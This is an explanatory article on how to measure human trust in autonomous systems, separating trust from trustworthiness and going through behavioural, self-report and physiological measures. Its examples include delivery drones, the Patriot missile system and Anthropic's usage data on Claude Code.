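# Measuring trust in autonomous systems: passive, active and historical measures

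## What is measured, and the three ways of gathering evidence

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues its goals without continuous human control, such as a self-driving car, a military robot, a delivery drone or a software agent that books travel. People still decide when to switch such a system on, how closely to watch it and when to take over, based partly on how much they trust it. Researchers began to measure that trust in earnest in the 1980s, as computers and automatic controllers became common. Many of their findings concern automation, meaning machines that carry out functions people used to perform. Later work has extended the same methods to autonomous systems.

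Everyday talk of "trust in the system" mixes a person's state of mind toward the system with the system's trustworthiness, which is how well it does what that person needs. A person can trust a bad drone or distrust a good one, so a number for one quantity cannot be used as a measure of the other. In what follows, "operator" means anyone who uses, supervises or depends on the system.

### Trust and reliance

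*Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), an introduction for military testers, reports that the literature holds more than a hundred definitions of trust in technology and more than sixty proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. Two definitions are the most influential. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn and colleagues, 2021) calls this definition classic. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which deals with trust between people at work, defines trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, based on the expectation that the other will do something important to the person who trusts, whether or not that person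 can monitor or control them.

The choice of definition affects what a measurer should ask. "Will the drone land safely?" measures an attitude. "Would you let it land in a schoolyard while you attend to another drone?" measures a willingness, and the answer depends on both what the person expects and what they stand to lose. For most purposes the attitude is the better thing to measure, and "trust" refers to that attitude from here on.

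Mayer and colleagues' model is still useful for showing what surrounds trust. Kohn and colleagues describe it as having six components, of which trust is only one. A person first judges the other party's ability, integrity (whether it keeps to principles the person accepts) and benevolence (whether its motives fit theirs). The person's general propensity to trust affects how that judgement turns into trust. If their trust outweighs the risk they perceive, they act, and the outcome affects how they judge the same three qualities next time. Lee and See adapted these qualities to machines as performance, process (how the machine does its work) and purpose (why someone built it). Kohn and colleagues warn that researchers often report measuring trust when they have measured something related to it, such as perceived ability or the risk-taking that follows trust.

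Measuring trust also requires a situation in which the operator has something to lose. An operator who is certain of the result, or fully controls it, does not need to trust the system. Experimenters therefore build in a possible loss. Lee and Moray had participants run pasteurization controllers with performance bonuses at stake, and Lyons and Stokes had participants plan convoy routes with a decision aid under the risk of a simulated attack. A rating from a sales demonstration records at best a first impression, because the viewer loses nothing if the system fails.

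Reliance is letting the system do the task or following its output. According to the abstract of *Trust in automation*, trust influences and guides reliance. It does not determine reliance, since people may rely on a system they do not trust or decline to rely on one they do.

People rely on systems they don't trust when the alternative is worse. Devitt's *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* gives the example of users who agree to unreasonable privacy policies because they want the app or cloud service. Someone who logged only these users' behaviour would see steady use and might mistake it for trust.

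Lee and Moray's work on automatic controllers shows the opposite case, trust without reliance. They asked operators how much they trusted the controller and how confident they were of doing the job by hand. The two answers together predict who will use the automation, since operators hand over control when their trust exceeds their self-confidence. An operator who trusts the controller but is more confident in their own skill will run the pump manually, and may keep doing so even if their trust rises.

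Researchers disagree about whether to measure trust through behaviour or self-report. Israelsen and Ahmed (2017), in *I can assure you ... that it's going to be all right*, prefer behaviour as the more direct and objective signal, noting that self-reported trust sometimes changes when behaviour does not. *Dynamic Human Trust Modeling of Autonomous Agents With Varying Capability and Strategy* (2024) cautions that, without careful thought, a measure of reliance "may just measure reliance", so that study asked people to report their trust. Both positions are reasonable because they serve different purposes. Someone who wants to predict what operators will do should look at behaviour, but explaining why they do it requires looking further.

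Reliance also comes in degrees. For example, a supervisor may let a drone fly itself but keep its camera feed open for the whole flight. Lee and See describe reliance as switching automation on or off, but they acknowledge that this is a simplification for ease of discussion.

### Trustworthiness

Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, gives a definition that suits testing: a system is trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well and does nothing undesirable when employed correctly, and that the people it is meant to work with will dependably employ it correctly. In Tate's example, a self-driving car that sometimes needs its driver to take sudden, decisive action after hours of boredom fails the last condition even if its software is excellent, because people are very bad at monitoring a task when they have nothing else to do in it. Tate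 also cites AI systems for reading medical images, which helped physicians find cancers in controlled experiments but raised costs without improving detection in clinical practice.

The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes trust from trustworthiness more simply. Trust is a personal, human feature that varies with many factors, while trustworthiness is a feature of the system that testers can measure more objectively. The guidebook puts effective performance first among the properties of a trustworthy system, followed by safety, security, reliability and several others, including the ability to report problems that the system cannot handle. The phrase "more objectively" fits something like landing accuracy better than it fits Tate's last condition, where the tester also has to test the operator.

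*Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems* (Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues, 2024) gives a more formal definition. A system is trustworthy in a scenario if it meets a user's requirements for that scenario, and trustworthy without qualification if it does so in every scenario within its operational design domain, the range of conditions its makers designed it for. Read literally, this definition is binary, but comparing trustworthiness with trust requires a degree. The natural one is how often the system meets the requirements in a given scenario. This figure holds only for stated operating conditions (the tasks, the environment and the system version), because repairs, updates and ageing sensors all change it.

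The word "trustworthiness" can mislead, because psychologists often use it to mean the ability, integrity and benevolence that a person perceives. A questionnaire about those perceptions measures the operator's view of the system and does not directly measure how well the system works.

### Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

An operator's trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness in the situation at hand. Overtrust is trust above that level, and undertrust is trust below it. Liebherr and colleagues treat calibration, like trustworthiness, as specific to a particular user, system and scenario. An invented case shows why all three must be stated.

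Suppose a delivery drone lands safely on 99 flights in 100 in calm air and on 80 in 100 in gusts. Its supervisor expects 95 safe landings in 100 whatever the weather. The supervisor trusts the drone slightly too little in calm air and far too much in gusts. If four flights in five take place in calm air, the drone's overall rate is about 95 in 100, so the supervisor's trust will seem almost perfectly calibrated to anyone who compares only the averages.

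The Patriot missile defence system shows the same pattern, with real losses. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, as Razin and Alexander recount, it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles it engaged. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18C, killing three airmen. The operators had the time and the means to see that these tracks were not missiles and to stop the engagements, but their training had taught them to trust the system without question. Earlier tests had included a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. The war brought tens of thousands of friendly sorties, many with features absent from the tests. Many factors contributed to the two shootdowns, but trust had carried over from intercepting missiles to telling friendly aircraft from missiles, and success at the first task was poor evidence about the second.

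The harm from undertrust is less visible. Operators who doubt a capable system take on extra work, micromanage it or leave it switched off. Lee and See distinguish two corresponding errors of reliance. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, and disuse is rejecting its capabilities. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and undertrust to disuse, but not always, because people do not always act according to how much they trust a system.

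Low trust in a poor system is calibrated trust, so a higher trust score is not necessarily an improvement. Several formulas express the size of the mismatch between trust and trustworthiness, and all of them need the two on a common scale. Finding that scale requires calibrating the measure, which means working out how its readings map onto a reference. This is different from calibrating a person's trust.

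### Passive, active and historical evidence

Evidence about either quantity can be passive, active or historical. Passive measures come from observing what happens anyway, without asking questions or adding events. Active measures involve the measurer doing something, such as asking a question or introducing a probe, which is an event staged to produce a revealing response. Historical measures come from records of past performance or past use. A table with these three kinds of measure as rows and the two quantities as columns has six cells, and the example of the delivery drone and its supervisor can fill all of them.

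| Evidence | The supervisor's trust | The drone's trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | How often the supervisor opens the camera feed during today's ordinary deliveries | How far from the marked spot the drone lands on those deliveries |
| Active | The supervisor's answer, before a flight, to "How likely is a safe landing?" | Whether the drone breaks off its descent when testers put a dummy on the landing spot |
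| Historical | The share of last year's flights in which the supervisor took manual control | Failed landings per thousand flights in last year's log |

Whether evidence is passive, active or historical depends on how the measurer gathers it, so the same act can provide any of the three kinds. A manual takeover is passive evidence if an observer notes it during today's shift, active evidence if testers provoked it with a false obstacle warning, and historical evidence if an analyst counts it in last year's log.

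Passive observation does not disturb the work, but the measurer can only observe situations that happen to arise. A month of calm weather, for example, provides no evidence about trust in the system during gusts. The reason for an action also remains unclear, since a supervisor may open the camera feed out of doubt, habit or boredom.

Active measures can produce rare situations on demand, but people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment. Tate reports this as one explanation for the disappointing record of the medical imaging systems outside the laboratory. Even a plain question can make a supervisor think about a risk they had not considered.

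Records provide exposure, which is the number of flights on which a failure could have happened and left a trace. For rare failures, records may be the only source with enough exposure. However, last year's log describes last year's software, weather and staff. It also mixes the two columns of the table, because a supervisor who takes over before every difficult landing keeps the drone's failure count low.

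### How this relates to other classifications

The more common way to sort trust measures is by how the person gives evidence. Kohn and colleagues reviewed the research on trust in automation and divided the thirty measures they found in use into self-report (what people answer), behavioural (what they do) and physiological (what their bodies do, for instance in neural activity). Sixteen of the thirty are self-report measures. All thirty concern the operator, so they fit into the left-hand column of the table.

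Self-report, behavioural and physiological measures can each be gathered in more than one way. Self-report is almost always active, because someone has to ask the question, but it is historical when an analyst uses old survey answers. Behavioural measures, such as manual takeovers, can be passive, active or historical. Physiological measures are passive when a sensor runs through an ordinary shift and active when testers time the reading to a probe, though the sensor may bother the person wearing it. Two measures gathered in the same way can disagree without either being faulty, because different types of measure capture different things. In Mayer and colleagues' model, questionnaires mostly capture perceived trustworthiness and the trust attitude, while behaviour captures the risk-taking that follows.

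Kintz, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *Estimation of Subjectively Reported Trust, Mental Workload, and Situation Awareness*, distinguish questionnaires, which they call obtrusive and usually impractical during operations, from "embedded measures", which they derive from operators' actions while working. This is close to the distinction between active and passive measures. In research on software agents that must choose partners, *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) groups methods for judging a partner by the evidence they use: past behaviour that the agent has observed, testimony from third parties, social relationships, and affiliations or certificates. The first two resemble historical evidence, but are used to assess trustworthiness.

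*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) separates perceived, demonstrated and actual trust. Its "demonstrated trust" is how well the system achieves the required performance in specific situations, so it belongs in the right-hand column despite its name.

The division into passive, active and historical evidence is a practical one and doesn't come from any particular author. The terms "active" and "passive" also have an established use describing the users of a technology rather than the measures, as in Lee's *Active and Passive User Trust in Sociotechnical Systems* (2015) and the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022).

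### Naming the decision first

Most projects cannot fill all six cells, and the choice among them depends on how the measurement will be used. Tate considers a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorize its use in specified contexts. Whether they do depends on whose trust is needed, how much confidence the risks and benefits call for, and how much confidence the evidence supports. A safety release for a test range and a safety certificate for a fielded system therefore need different arguments, even for the same vehicle.

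Audiences also differ in what evidence they consider. When American Airlines brought the Boeing 737 Max back into service, it publicized that the first flight carried the company's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate observes that this was irrelevant to regulators, but that the public might well take it into account. In the table's terms, this evidence could change trust but had no bearing on the aircraft's trustworthiness.

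The drone company might want to know whether one supervisor can handle eight drones instead of four. That depends mainly on reliance, meaning whether the supervisor will leave a drone alone long enough to attend to the others and look back at the right moments. Passive observation of ordinary shifts, perhaps with a few probes, would answer much of the question, and a trust rating would add little. A regulator deciding whether to allow deliveries to schoolyards needs evidence from the right-hand column, for schoolyards and the current software, with enough exposure to learn something about rare accidents. A training manager needs both columns for the same weather, because neither alone shows whether the supervisor should trust the drone more or less.

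The decision also determines how precise the estimate must be and which kind of error is worse. An estimate too rough to justify licensing flights over a school may be good enough for choosing which supervisors to retrain.

People who collect measurements before deciding how to use them tend to keep whichever number is easiest to raise. On this point, the Department of Defense guidebook cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Trust ratings are especially vulnerable to this because, as Razin and Alexander note, vendors generally have an interest in maximizing trust. If the drone company aimed for higher trust ratings, it could count a supervisor who stopped watching the landings in gusty weather as a success.

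## Reading trust from what operators do

The easiest evidence to collect about an operator's trust is often a log that the system already keeps. A delivery drone's log records when the supervisor took control, and a coding tool's log records which edits the programmer accepted. These passive measures cover every task, but behaviour depends on many things besides trust.

Nearly all of them are rates, the number of times operators did something divided by the number of chances they had to do it.

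| Measure | Formula | Log fields |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation rate | Tasks given to the system ÷ tasks the operator was free to give it | Whether the system was available; who switched it on; whether a prompt came first |
| Agreement rate | Recommendations followed ÷ recommendations received | The recommendation; the operator's final decision |
| Intervention rate | Tasks in which the operator overrode the system or took over ÷ tasks the system was doing | Every change of control; who started it |
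| Checking rate | Tasks or outputs checked ÷ those the operator could have checked | Every opening of a camera feed, source or test result |
| Response time | Median of (time of first action − time of event), over all events that called for a response | Both times; events that got no response |

Every record should also carry the operator, the task, the system version and the conditions, such as wind speed for a drone.

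The denominator counts opportunities rather than hours because operators can have different numbers of opportunities in the same time. Suppose two supervisors each take over from their drones three times in a ten-hour shift, but one oversees 30 landings and the other 120. Both intervene 0.3 times an hour, but the first intervenes in 10% of landings and the second in 2.5%. An opportunity counts only if the operator could have delegated the task, so a parcel that went by van because the drone was under repair is not a refusal to delegate.

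### Delegation

Delegation is usually a strong sign of trust, because the operator gives up control they could have kept. But it may not match the trust that operators report. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) describes a US Army experiment in which 17 military aviators handled four simulated cockpit tasks at once. Automation was available for all four. The experimenters logged delegation when an aviator switched it on unprompted, and compliance when an aviator switched it on after an on-screen prompt.

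Self-reported trust predicted neither prompted nor unprompted use. Aviators delegated more on some tasks than others, especially tracking a target and managing resources, and they followed prompts more when they reported a higher workload. With only 17 people, the experiment could easily have missed a modest link between trust and use. It still shows why analysts should separate prompted from unprompted use, and why a delegation rate pooled over different tasks is hard to interpret.

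A larger experiment did find a link between trust and delegation. Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026), in *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, showed each of 56 people seven of an AI system's answers to questions about short videos. After each answer, participants rated their trust from 0 to 4 and said whether, on a similar task in future, they would reject the AI's help, use it but verify the output, or delegate fully. When a person's trust was one point above their own average, their odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation were about 15 times higher. Yet participants chose to verify or reject in 79.3% of the trials with a trust rating of 3 or 4.

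These results are compatible. A change in how much a person delegates may be good evidence that their trust has changed, but the amount they delegate is much weaker evidence of how much they trust the system, because people who trust a system often still want to check it. However, the choices were hypothetical and had no consequences.

Chiatti and colleagues propose logging how much of a task a person actually hands over to the system, what checking they do afterwards, and whether and how they take back control, though the proposal is still untested. A supervisor who delegates a whole flight and retakes control when the drone drifts may be overseeing it better than one who delegates only the cruise and never looks. A single label such as "delegated" would hide that difference.

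### Agreement with recommendations

For systems that advise, the simplest measure is how often the operator's decision matches the advice. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes a "reliance rate", the proportion of all decisions that agree with the advice.

Two competent parties often agree without influencing each other. If an operator and a system each get 90% of yes-or-no questions right, and their errors are independent, they will agree on 82% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) even if the operator never reads the system's advice. As *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out, agreement alone does not show how the advice affected the person.

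The switch fraction avoids this problem. Among cases in which the operator's first decision differed from the advice, it is the share in which they changed their decision to match. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that it can be calculated without knowing the correct answer. It therefore doesn't show whether switching was wise, which depends on how well the system performs. The log must also include a decision made before the operator saw the advice. If the normal workflow already records one, the measure is passive, but adding that step just to measure trust makes it active.

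Switching seems to follow trust. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) grouped interactions by the user's last trust rating and compared the groups' switch rates. The correlations between trust and switching ranged from 0.796 to 0.949, depending on the task. Correlations between group averages tend to be high because averaging cancels out individual variation, so one operator's decision to switch is a much weaker indicator of that operator's trust.

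### Compliance and reliance

Systems that raise alarms require two separate measures, compliance and reliance. Compliance means acting when the system gives an alert, and reliance, in the narrower sense used in research on alarms, means not acting when the system is silent. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) credits the distinction to Joachim Meyer and describes the two as somewhat independent and affected by different factors.

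Suppose a drone warns of an obstacle on 40 landings, and its supervisor takes over on 30 of them. On another 500 landings it gives no warning, and the supervisor leaves it alone on 480. Compliance is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%, and reliance is 480 ÷ 500, or 96%. An overall intervention rate would combine the 30 takeovers after warnings with the 20 without one, giving 50 ÷ 540, or 9.3%. That rate is a poor measure of trust because it mixes takeovers that show trust in the drone's warnings with takeovers that suggest doubt about the drone.

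False alarms and misses also have different effects. A supervisor who meets many false alarms has reason to ignore the next alarm, and one who has seen the drone miss obstacles has reason to watch it when it is silent. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports that earlier studies often found false alarms did more damage to trust and performance than misses. But it also cites an experiment in which the two did similar damage when both were easy to spot, and notes that a miss by an automatic train can kill someone while a false alarm may only cause a delay. The log should therefore record recent errors by type.

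If the analyst can later establish which events were real hazards, signal detection theory gives a finer measure. It estimates the operator's cutoff, meaning how strong the evidence must be before they treat something as a hazard. In the standard model the cutoff is

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)],

where H is the share of real hazards the operator acts on, F is the share of harmless events they act on, and z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. The analyst calculates c separately for alerts and for silence. A supervisor who acts on 95% of hazards and 50% of harmless events after an alert has a cutoff of about −0.8. If the same supervisor acts on 60% and 5% when the drone is silent, the cutoff is about +0.7. Someone who ignored the alerts would have the same cutoff in both cases, so the gap of 1.5 measures how much the alerts influence this supervisor.

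A supervisor's inaction is hard to interpret on its own, because an attentive supervisor who sees no problem and an inattentive one who would miss a problem both do nothing. Researchers can plant errors to tell the two apart.

Comparing published figures for "reliance" requires checking the formula, because the term also has other meanings. Ranes and colleagues use it for the share of time the automation is on, and some researchers use it for the number of times people ask a system for advice.

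### Interventions and checks

An intervention is usually a fairly strong sign of distrust. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* cites work by Lee and Moray suggesting that operators are reluctant to switch between automatic and manual control, so their doubt has to be strong enough to overcome that reluctance. Takeovers that the system requests should be counted separately, because they provide little information about the operator's doubts.

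The intervention rate covers only tasks the operator has delegated, so it can fall as trust falls. A supervisor who loses confidence in a drone's landings in gusts may begin flying those landings by hand from the start. The drone then handles only the easy landings, the supervisor rarely intervenes, and the falling intervention rate looks like growing trust. Checking the delegation rate as well shows that the supervisor is delegating fewer landings.

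Checking is weaker evidence of distrust. In Chiatti and colleagues' experiment, participants chose to verify in 58.7% of trials, more often than they chose any other option, and often did so when their trust was high. Kohn and colleagues' review cites evidence that people may also check routinely when they have too little to do. In a simple count, opening a camera feed for two seconds and replaying an entire landing each count as one check, so the log should also record how long each check lasted, though it will still miss glances at a feed that is already open.

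### Response time

Trust can affect two kinds of response time in opposite ways, so averaging them would be meaningless. Operators tend to accept or reject advice faster when they trust it, because they deliberate less. But when they trust a system to handle a task, they may react more slowly to a problem in that task, because they are not ready to step in. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* describes the evidence on this second effect as mixed.

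If the analyst drops events with no response, an operator who answers two alarms quickly and misses eight will look fast. A better approach is to count each missed event as slower than any recorded response when finding the median response time, and to report the share of events that got a response within a fixed time.

Operators may also decide faster because they are confident in their own judgement. Dechant, Poeller and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics*, had 146 people judge whether tweets were offensive while a simulated AI system suggested answers. People who reported more trust took less time and moved the mouse faster and along a shorter path. But trust explained only a small part of the variation, and people's confidence in their own answers had a similar effect.

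### When two measures seem to disagree

The largest published example of these measures in ordinary use comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It analyses logs from late 2025 and early 2026 for Claude Code, the company's AI programming agent. By default, users have to approve each of the agent's actions, but they can switch to full auto-approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions.

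The study also measured how often users interrupted a turn, which lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. Auto-approval, read as a delegation rate, suggests that trust rises with experience, but interruptions, read as an intervention rate, suggest that it falls.

Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how people supervise the agent. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong. On this account, they have come to trust the agent more but still monitor it.

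A shift toward auto-approved sessions could even produce the whole rise in interruptions. Suppose users interrupt 1% of turns in sessions where they approve each action and 21% in auto-approved sessions, and that both kinds of session have the same number of turns. If auto-approved sessions grow from 20% to 40% of the total, the overall interruption rate rises from 5% to 9%, although the rate within each kind of session hasn't changed. These rates are invented, and the gap between them may be unrealistically wide, but a smaller gap would still explain part of the rise.

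Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more human input, as Anthropic acknowledges. They may also have differed from other users from the start. The auto-approval figures cover accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

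Many interruptions also have little to do with distrust. Anthropic had its Claude model sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and 7% when the user had received enough help to carry on alone. A correction may reflect doubt about the agent's work, but someone who stops the agent because they already have what they need is not showing distrust.

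By contrast, interventions among Anthropic's own staff fell from an average of 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This figure is per session and the earlier one is per turn, so they are not directly comparable. The published rates can't show whether trust itself changed. To find out, an analyst would follow the same users over time on similar tasks and calculate the interruption rate separately for each approval setting. The rates also come from one product used mostly for software, where people can test the results fairly easily.

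### Other causes of the same behaviour

Busy operators may leave a system alone because they have no attention to spare. This is consistent with Ranes and colleagues' experiment, where aviators followed more prompts when their workload was higher. To account for this, researchers can log how much else the operator was doing, such as the number of drones in the air, and compare only periods with similar workloads.

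Lee and Moray found that operators weigh their trust in a system against their self-confidence. A supervisor who has just finished a course in manual flying may therefore delegate less while trusting the drone as much as before. Records of training and manual performance help to detect this, but asking Lee and Moray's two questions from time to time is more direct.

Default settings produce behaviour that the operator did not choose. If the camera feed opens automatically at every landing, the checking rate will be 100% however much the operator trusts the system. The log should record which setting was in force and whether the operator had changed it. Deliberately changing the setting is better evidence of trust or distrust than leaving it at the default. Analysts should not combine figures from before and after the default changed in one series.

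How often supervisors intervene can also depend on how much effort it takes and what it disrupts. A worried supervisor may tolerate a rough descent if taking control means abandoning a delivery, but may intervene at the slightest wobble if it takes one tap. Analysts should record the time and steps that each action requires, and avoid comparing intervention rates between interfaces where these differ. It also helps to track an easy action, such as opening the feed, alongside a more demanding one, because doubt that is too weak to cause a takeover may still lead to extra checks.

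Task difficulty affects every measure in the table. Operators have more reason to step in on hard tasks, and the mix of tasks changes from month to month. To correct for this, analysts can calculate rates separately for each level of difficulty and then combine them using a fixed mix. They must assign difficulty from information available beforehand, such as the wind forecast, because defining "hard" landings as those where the supervisor intervened would make the comparison circular.

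### A worked example

Suppose a supervisor oversees 400 landings a month. Calm landings are easy and gusty ones are hard.

| | Easy landings | Hard landings | All landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 2 interventions in 100 (2%) | 30 in 300 (10%) | 32 in 400 (8%) |
| Month 2 | 9 in 300 (3%) | 12 in 100 (12%) | 21 in 400 (5.25%) |

The supervisor intervened more often on both easy and hard landings. The overall rate fell from 8% to 5.25%, which looks like growing trust, only because hard landings went from three-quarters of the work to one-quarter. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

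To remove the effect, the analyst applies the same mix to both months. If half the landings are easy and half are hard, the rate is (2% + 10%) ÷ 2 = 6% for month 1 and (3% + 12%) ÷ 2 = 7.5% for month 2. With month 1's actual mix, the rate rises from 8% to 9.75%. The size of the rise depends on the mix, so the analyst should choose the mix before looking at the results.

With this many landings, the 1.5-point rise in the equal mix could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2.5 to +5.5 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats every landing as independent, and one bad landing can make a supervisor nervous for the rest of the day. These two months give no good evidence that trust changed in either direction, although the headline rate dropped by a third.

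### Predicting trust from movement

Some researchers train a model to estimate trust from many small behaviours at once. Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, had 14 people work with a robot arm that poured coarse salt, which they were told was a hazardous chemical, into a beaker they were holding. Each person did the task 16 times while the robot varied its speed, its distance from them and the height of its arm. Sensors tracked the person's movements, including how soon they started moving after the robot did and how closely their hand speed matched the robot's.

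The reference measure of trust was participants' choices between robot movements. After each new movement, participants said whether it promoted trust better than their favourite so far. This gave 15 choices per person and 210 in all. The best model predicted these choices with 84.07% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing on the balanced data.

That figure is probably too optimistic for new operators. The team added 630 synthetic samples to the original 210, plus more to balance the two classes, and labelled the 630 by their similarity to real ones. The paper describes this step before the split into training and test data, so the test data may have contained near copies of training examples. The split also did not keep each person's data together, so the model could learn the habits of people who also appeared in the test data. It would be stricter to train the model on 13 people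 and test it on the fourteenth, using only real samples.

The model also predicts which of two robot movements a person prefers, but a person can prefer one robot to another while trusting neither. Some of its inputs describe the robot's motion, such as how jerky it is, so part of its accuracy may come from information about the robot rather than the person. The same behaviour could also mean different things in different people. One participant tended to prefer the new movement when paying more attention to the task, and another when paying less.

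## Gaze and bodily signals

Sensors can record behavior that a click log misses, such as an operator glancing at a camera feed that is already open. They can also record changes in the heart, skin and brain, all without interrupting the work. No sensor measures trust directly, so researchers have to infer it from something else, such as attention or stress.

| Signal | What the sensor registers | Why researchers link it to trust |
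|---|---|---|
| Gaze | Where the eyes rest, for how long, and how often they return | People watch a system less closely when they trust it |
| Heart | The time between beats, which gives heart rate and its variability | Stress tends to raise the rate and lower the variability, and depending on a doubtful system is stressful |
| Skin conductance | How easily a tiny current passes through the skin, which depends on sweat | Arousal makes people sweat, and they should be calmer with a system they trust |
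| Brain activity | Voltages on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) or oxygen in the blood near the brain's surface (near-infrared spectroscopy) | Attention, effort and reactions to errors may change with trust |

### Gaze

Gaze needs the fewest assumptions, because looking at a system is a way of checking it. Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2016), in *Keep Your Scanners Peeled*, tracked the eyes of 35 people doing a visually demanding task in a driving simulator while the car drove itself. Drivers who reported more trust checked on the automation less often. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, describe an earlier experiment on automated parking in which people spent more time watching the system they trusted less.

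How a look relates to trust depends on what the person is looking at. In *Investigating shifts in driver attention and trust*, 34 people used a simulated car that drove itself for part of the trip. Those with higher trust looked at the in-vehicle displays more often and for longer. An analyst who counted every look at a display as a check on the car would have wrongly concluded that they trusted it less. In a study of drone supervisors, the analyst should decide beforehand which parts of the screen count as monitoring the drone.

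*Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams* reports that people looked back at their autonomous teammate more often in complex environments and less often when the teammate was more versatile. The effect of complexity may have nothing to do with trust, because people also look more when there is more to see.

### Heart, skin and brain

Stress activates the sympathetic nervous system, which speeds up the heart and makes the skin sweat. *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review, reports that lower skin conductance, which suggests lower mental load and arousal, is associated with higher trust in automation. *Persona-PhysioSync AV* describes an experiment in which people travelled the same route with a human driver and an automated one. They reported trusting the human driver more, and their skin conductance was consistent with those reports.

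Heart rate is harder to interpret because the same event can raise or lower it, depending on what people have heard about the danger. *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (2025) compared people who had received high-risk or low-risk information before an automated drive with errors. When a support vehicle approached, heart rate fell in the low-risk group and rose abruptly in the high-risk group.

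Researchers can also measure the brain's response in the second or so after an event. Stites and colleagues had people watch a simulated algorithm that was right 60% or 90% of the time. An earlier experiment had found that one brain response to an algorithm's errors was larger in people who trusted it more, but Stites and colleagues did not replicate this. A later response was larger when the more reliable algorithm made an error. That response resembles the brain's usual reaction to rare events, so it may reflect surprise. Only one of their 12 correlations between brain responses and trust was significant, which is weak evidence for a marker of trust.

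### From raw signal to trust estimate

The analyst first removes disturbances such as blinks and loose contacts, then adjusts for the person's baseline. Suppose one drone supervisor's heart beats 60 times a minute at rest and another's beats 80 times, and both reach 85 during a gusty landing. The readings are the same, but the rises are 25 and 5. Analysts can subtract the resting value, divide by it, or standardize the reading:

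z = (x − m) ÷ s,

where x is the reading, m is the person's average and s is their standard deviation. Standardizing also adjusts for people whose signals vary more widely, but it requires earlier readings from the same person at work.

Next, the analyst divides the recording into time windows and pairs each with a trust rating. Very short windows give poor estimates of heart rate variability, which takes many beats to measure, but a ten-minute window would mix a drone's mistake with the calm flying before and after it. The analyst then calculates features for each window, such as average heart rate or the number of looks at the camera feed, and fits a model that predicts the ratings from these features.

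The last step is to test the model on data it has not seen, preferably from new people. *Understanding Trust Toward Human versus AI-generated Health Information* (2025) predicted trust in health information from gaze, heart and skin signals, each time training the model on all participants but one and testing it on the one left out. It notes that models based on such signals are known to generalize poorly.

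### A model with six kinds of sensor

In *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, Rindfuss and colleagues (2025) combined more kinds of sensors than any earlier trust study they knew of. Twelve people worked with a simulated autonomous system that searched satellite data for troop movements. Two new classifications appeared every 30 seconds, and participants could leave them unchanged or open the images and judge for themselves. Participants also chose places on a map for the satellites to photograph, and could earn a bonus for good performance.

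Each participant came in on four days and worked with a different version of the system each day. The versions were right 67% or 84% of the time and used either terse or natural language. Each day had six trials of six minutes. Every 45 seconds the task paused, and participants used a slider to rate their agreement with "I trust this autonomous system". They gave eight ratings per trial, for a total of 2,304.

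The sensors recorded heartbeats, breathing, skin conductance, eye movements, EEG and blood oxygen in the brain. The team calculated about 680 features from these signals, button clicks and background questionnaires. They used a statistical method called LASSO to discard the less useful features, then fitted a linear regression to the rest. The models kept 320 predictors on average.

To test the approach, the team held back one random trial per person per day, fitted the model to the other five and predicted the missing ratings. They repeated this ten times with different random trials. The average accuracy was Q² = 0.64, where

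Q² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) ÷ (sum of squared differences between the ratings and their mean).

A score of 0 means the model predicts no better than always guessing the mean rating, and 1 means its predictions are perfect. The typical (root-mean-square) error was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.83 on the training data, so it had partly fitted quirks of those data.

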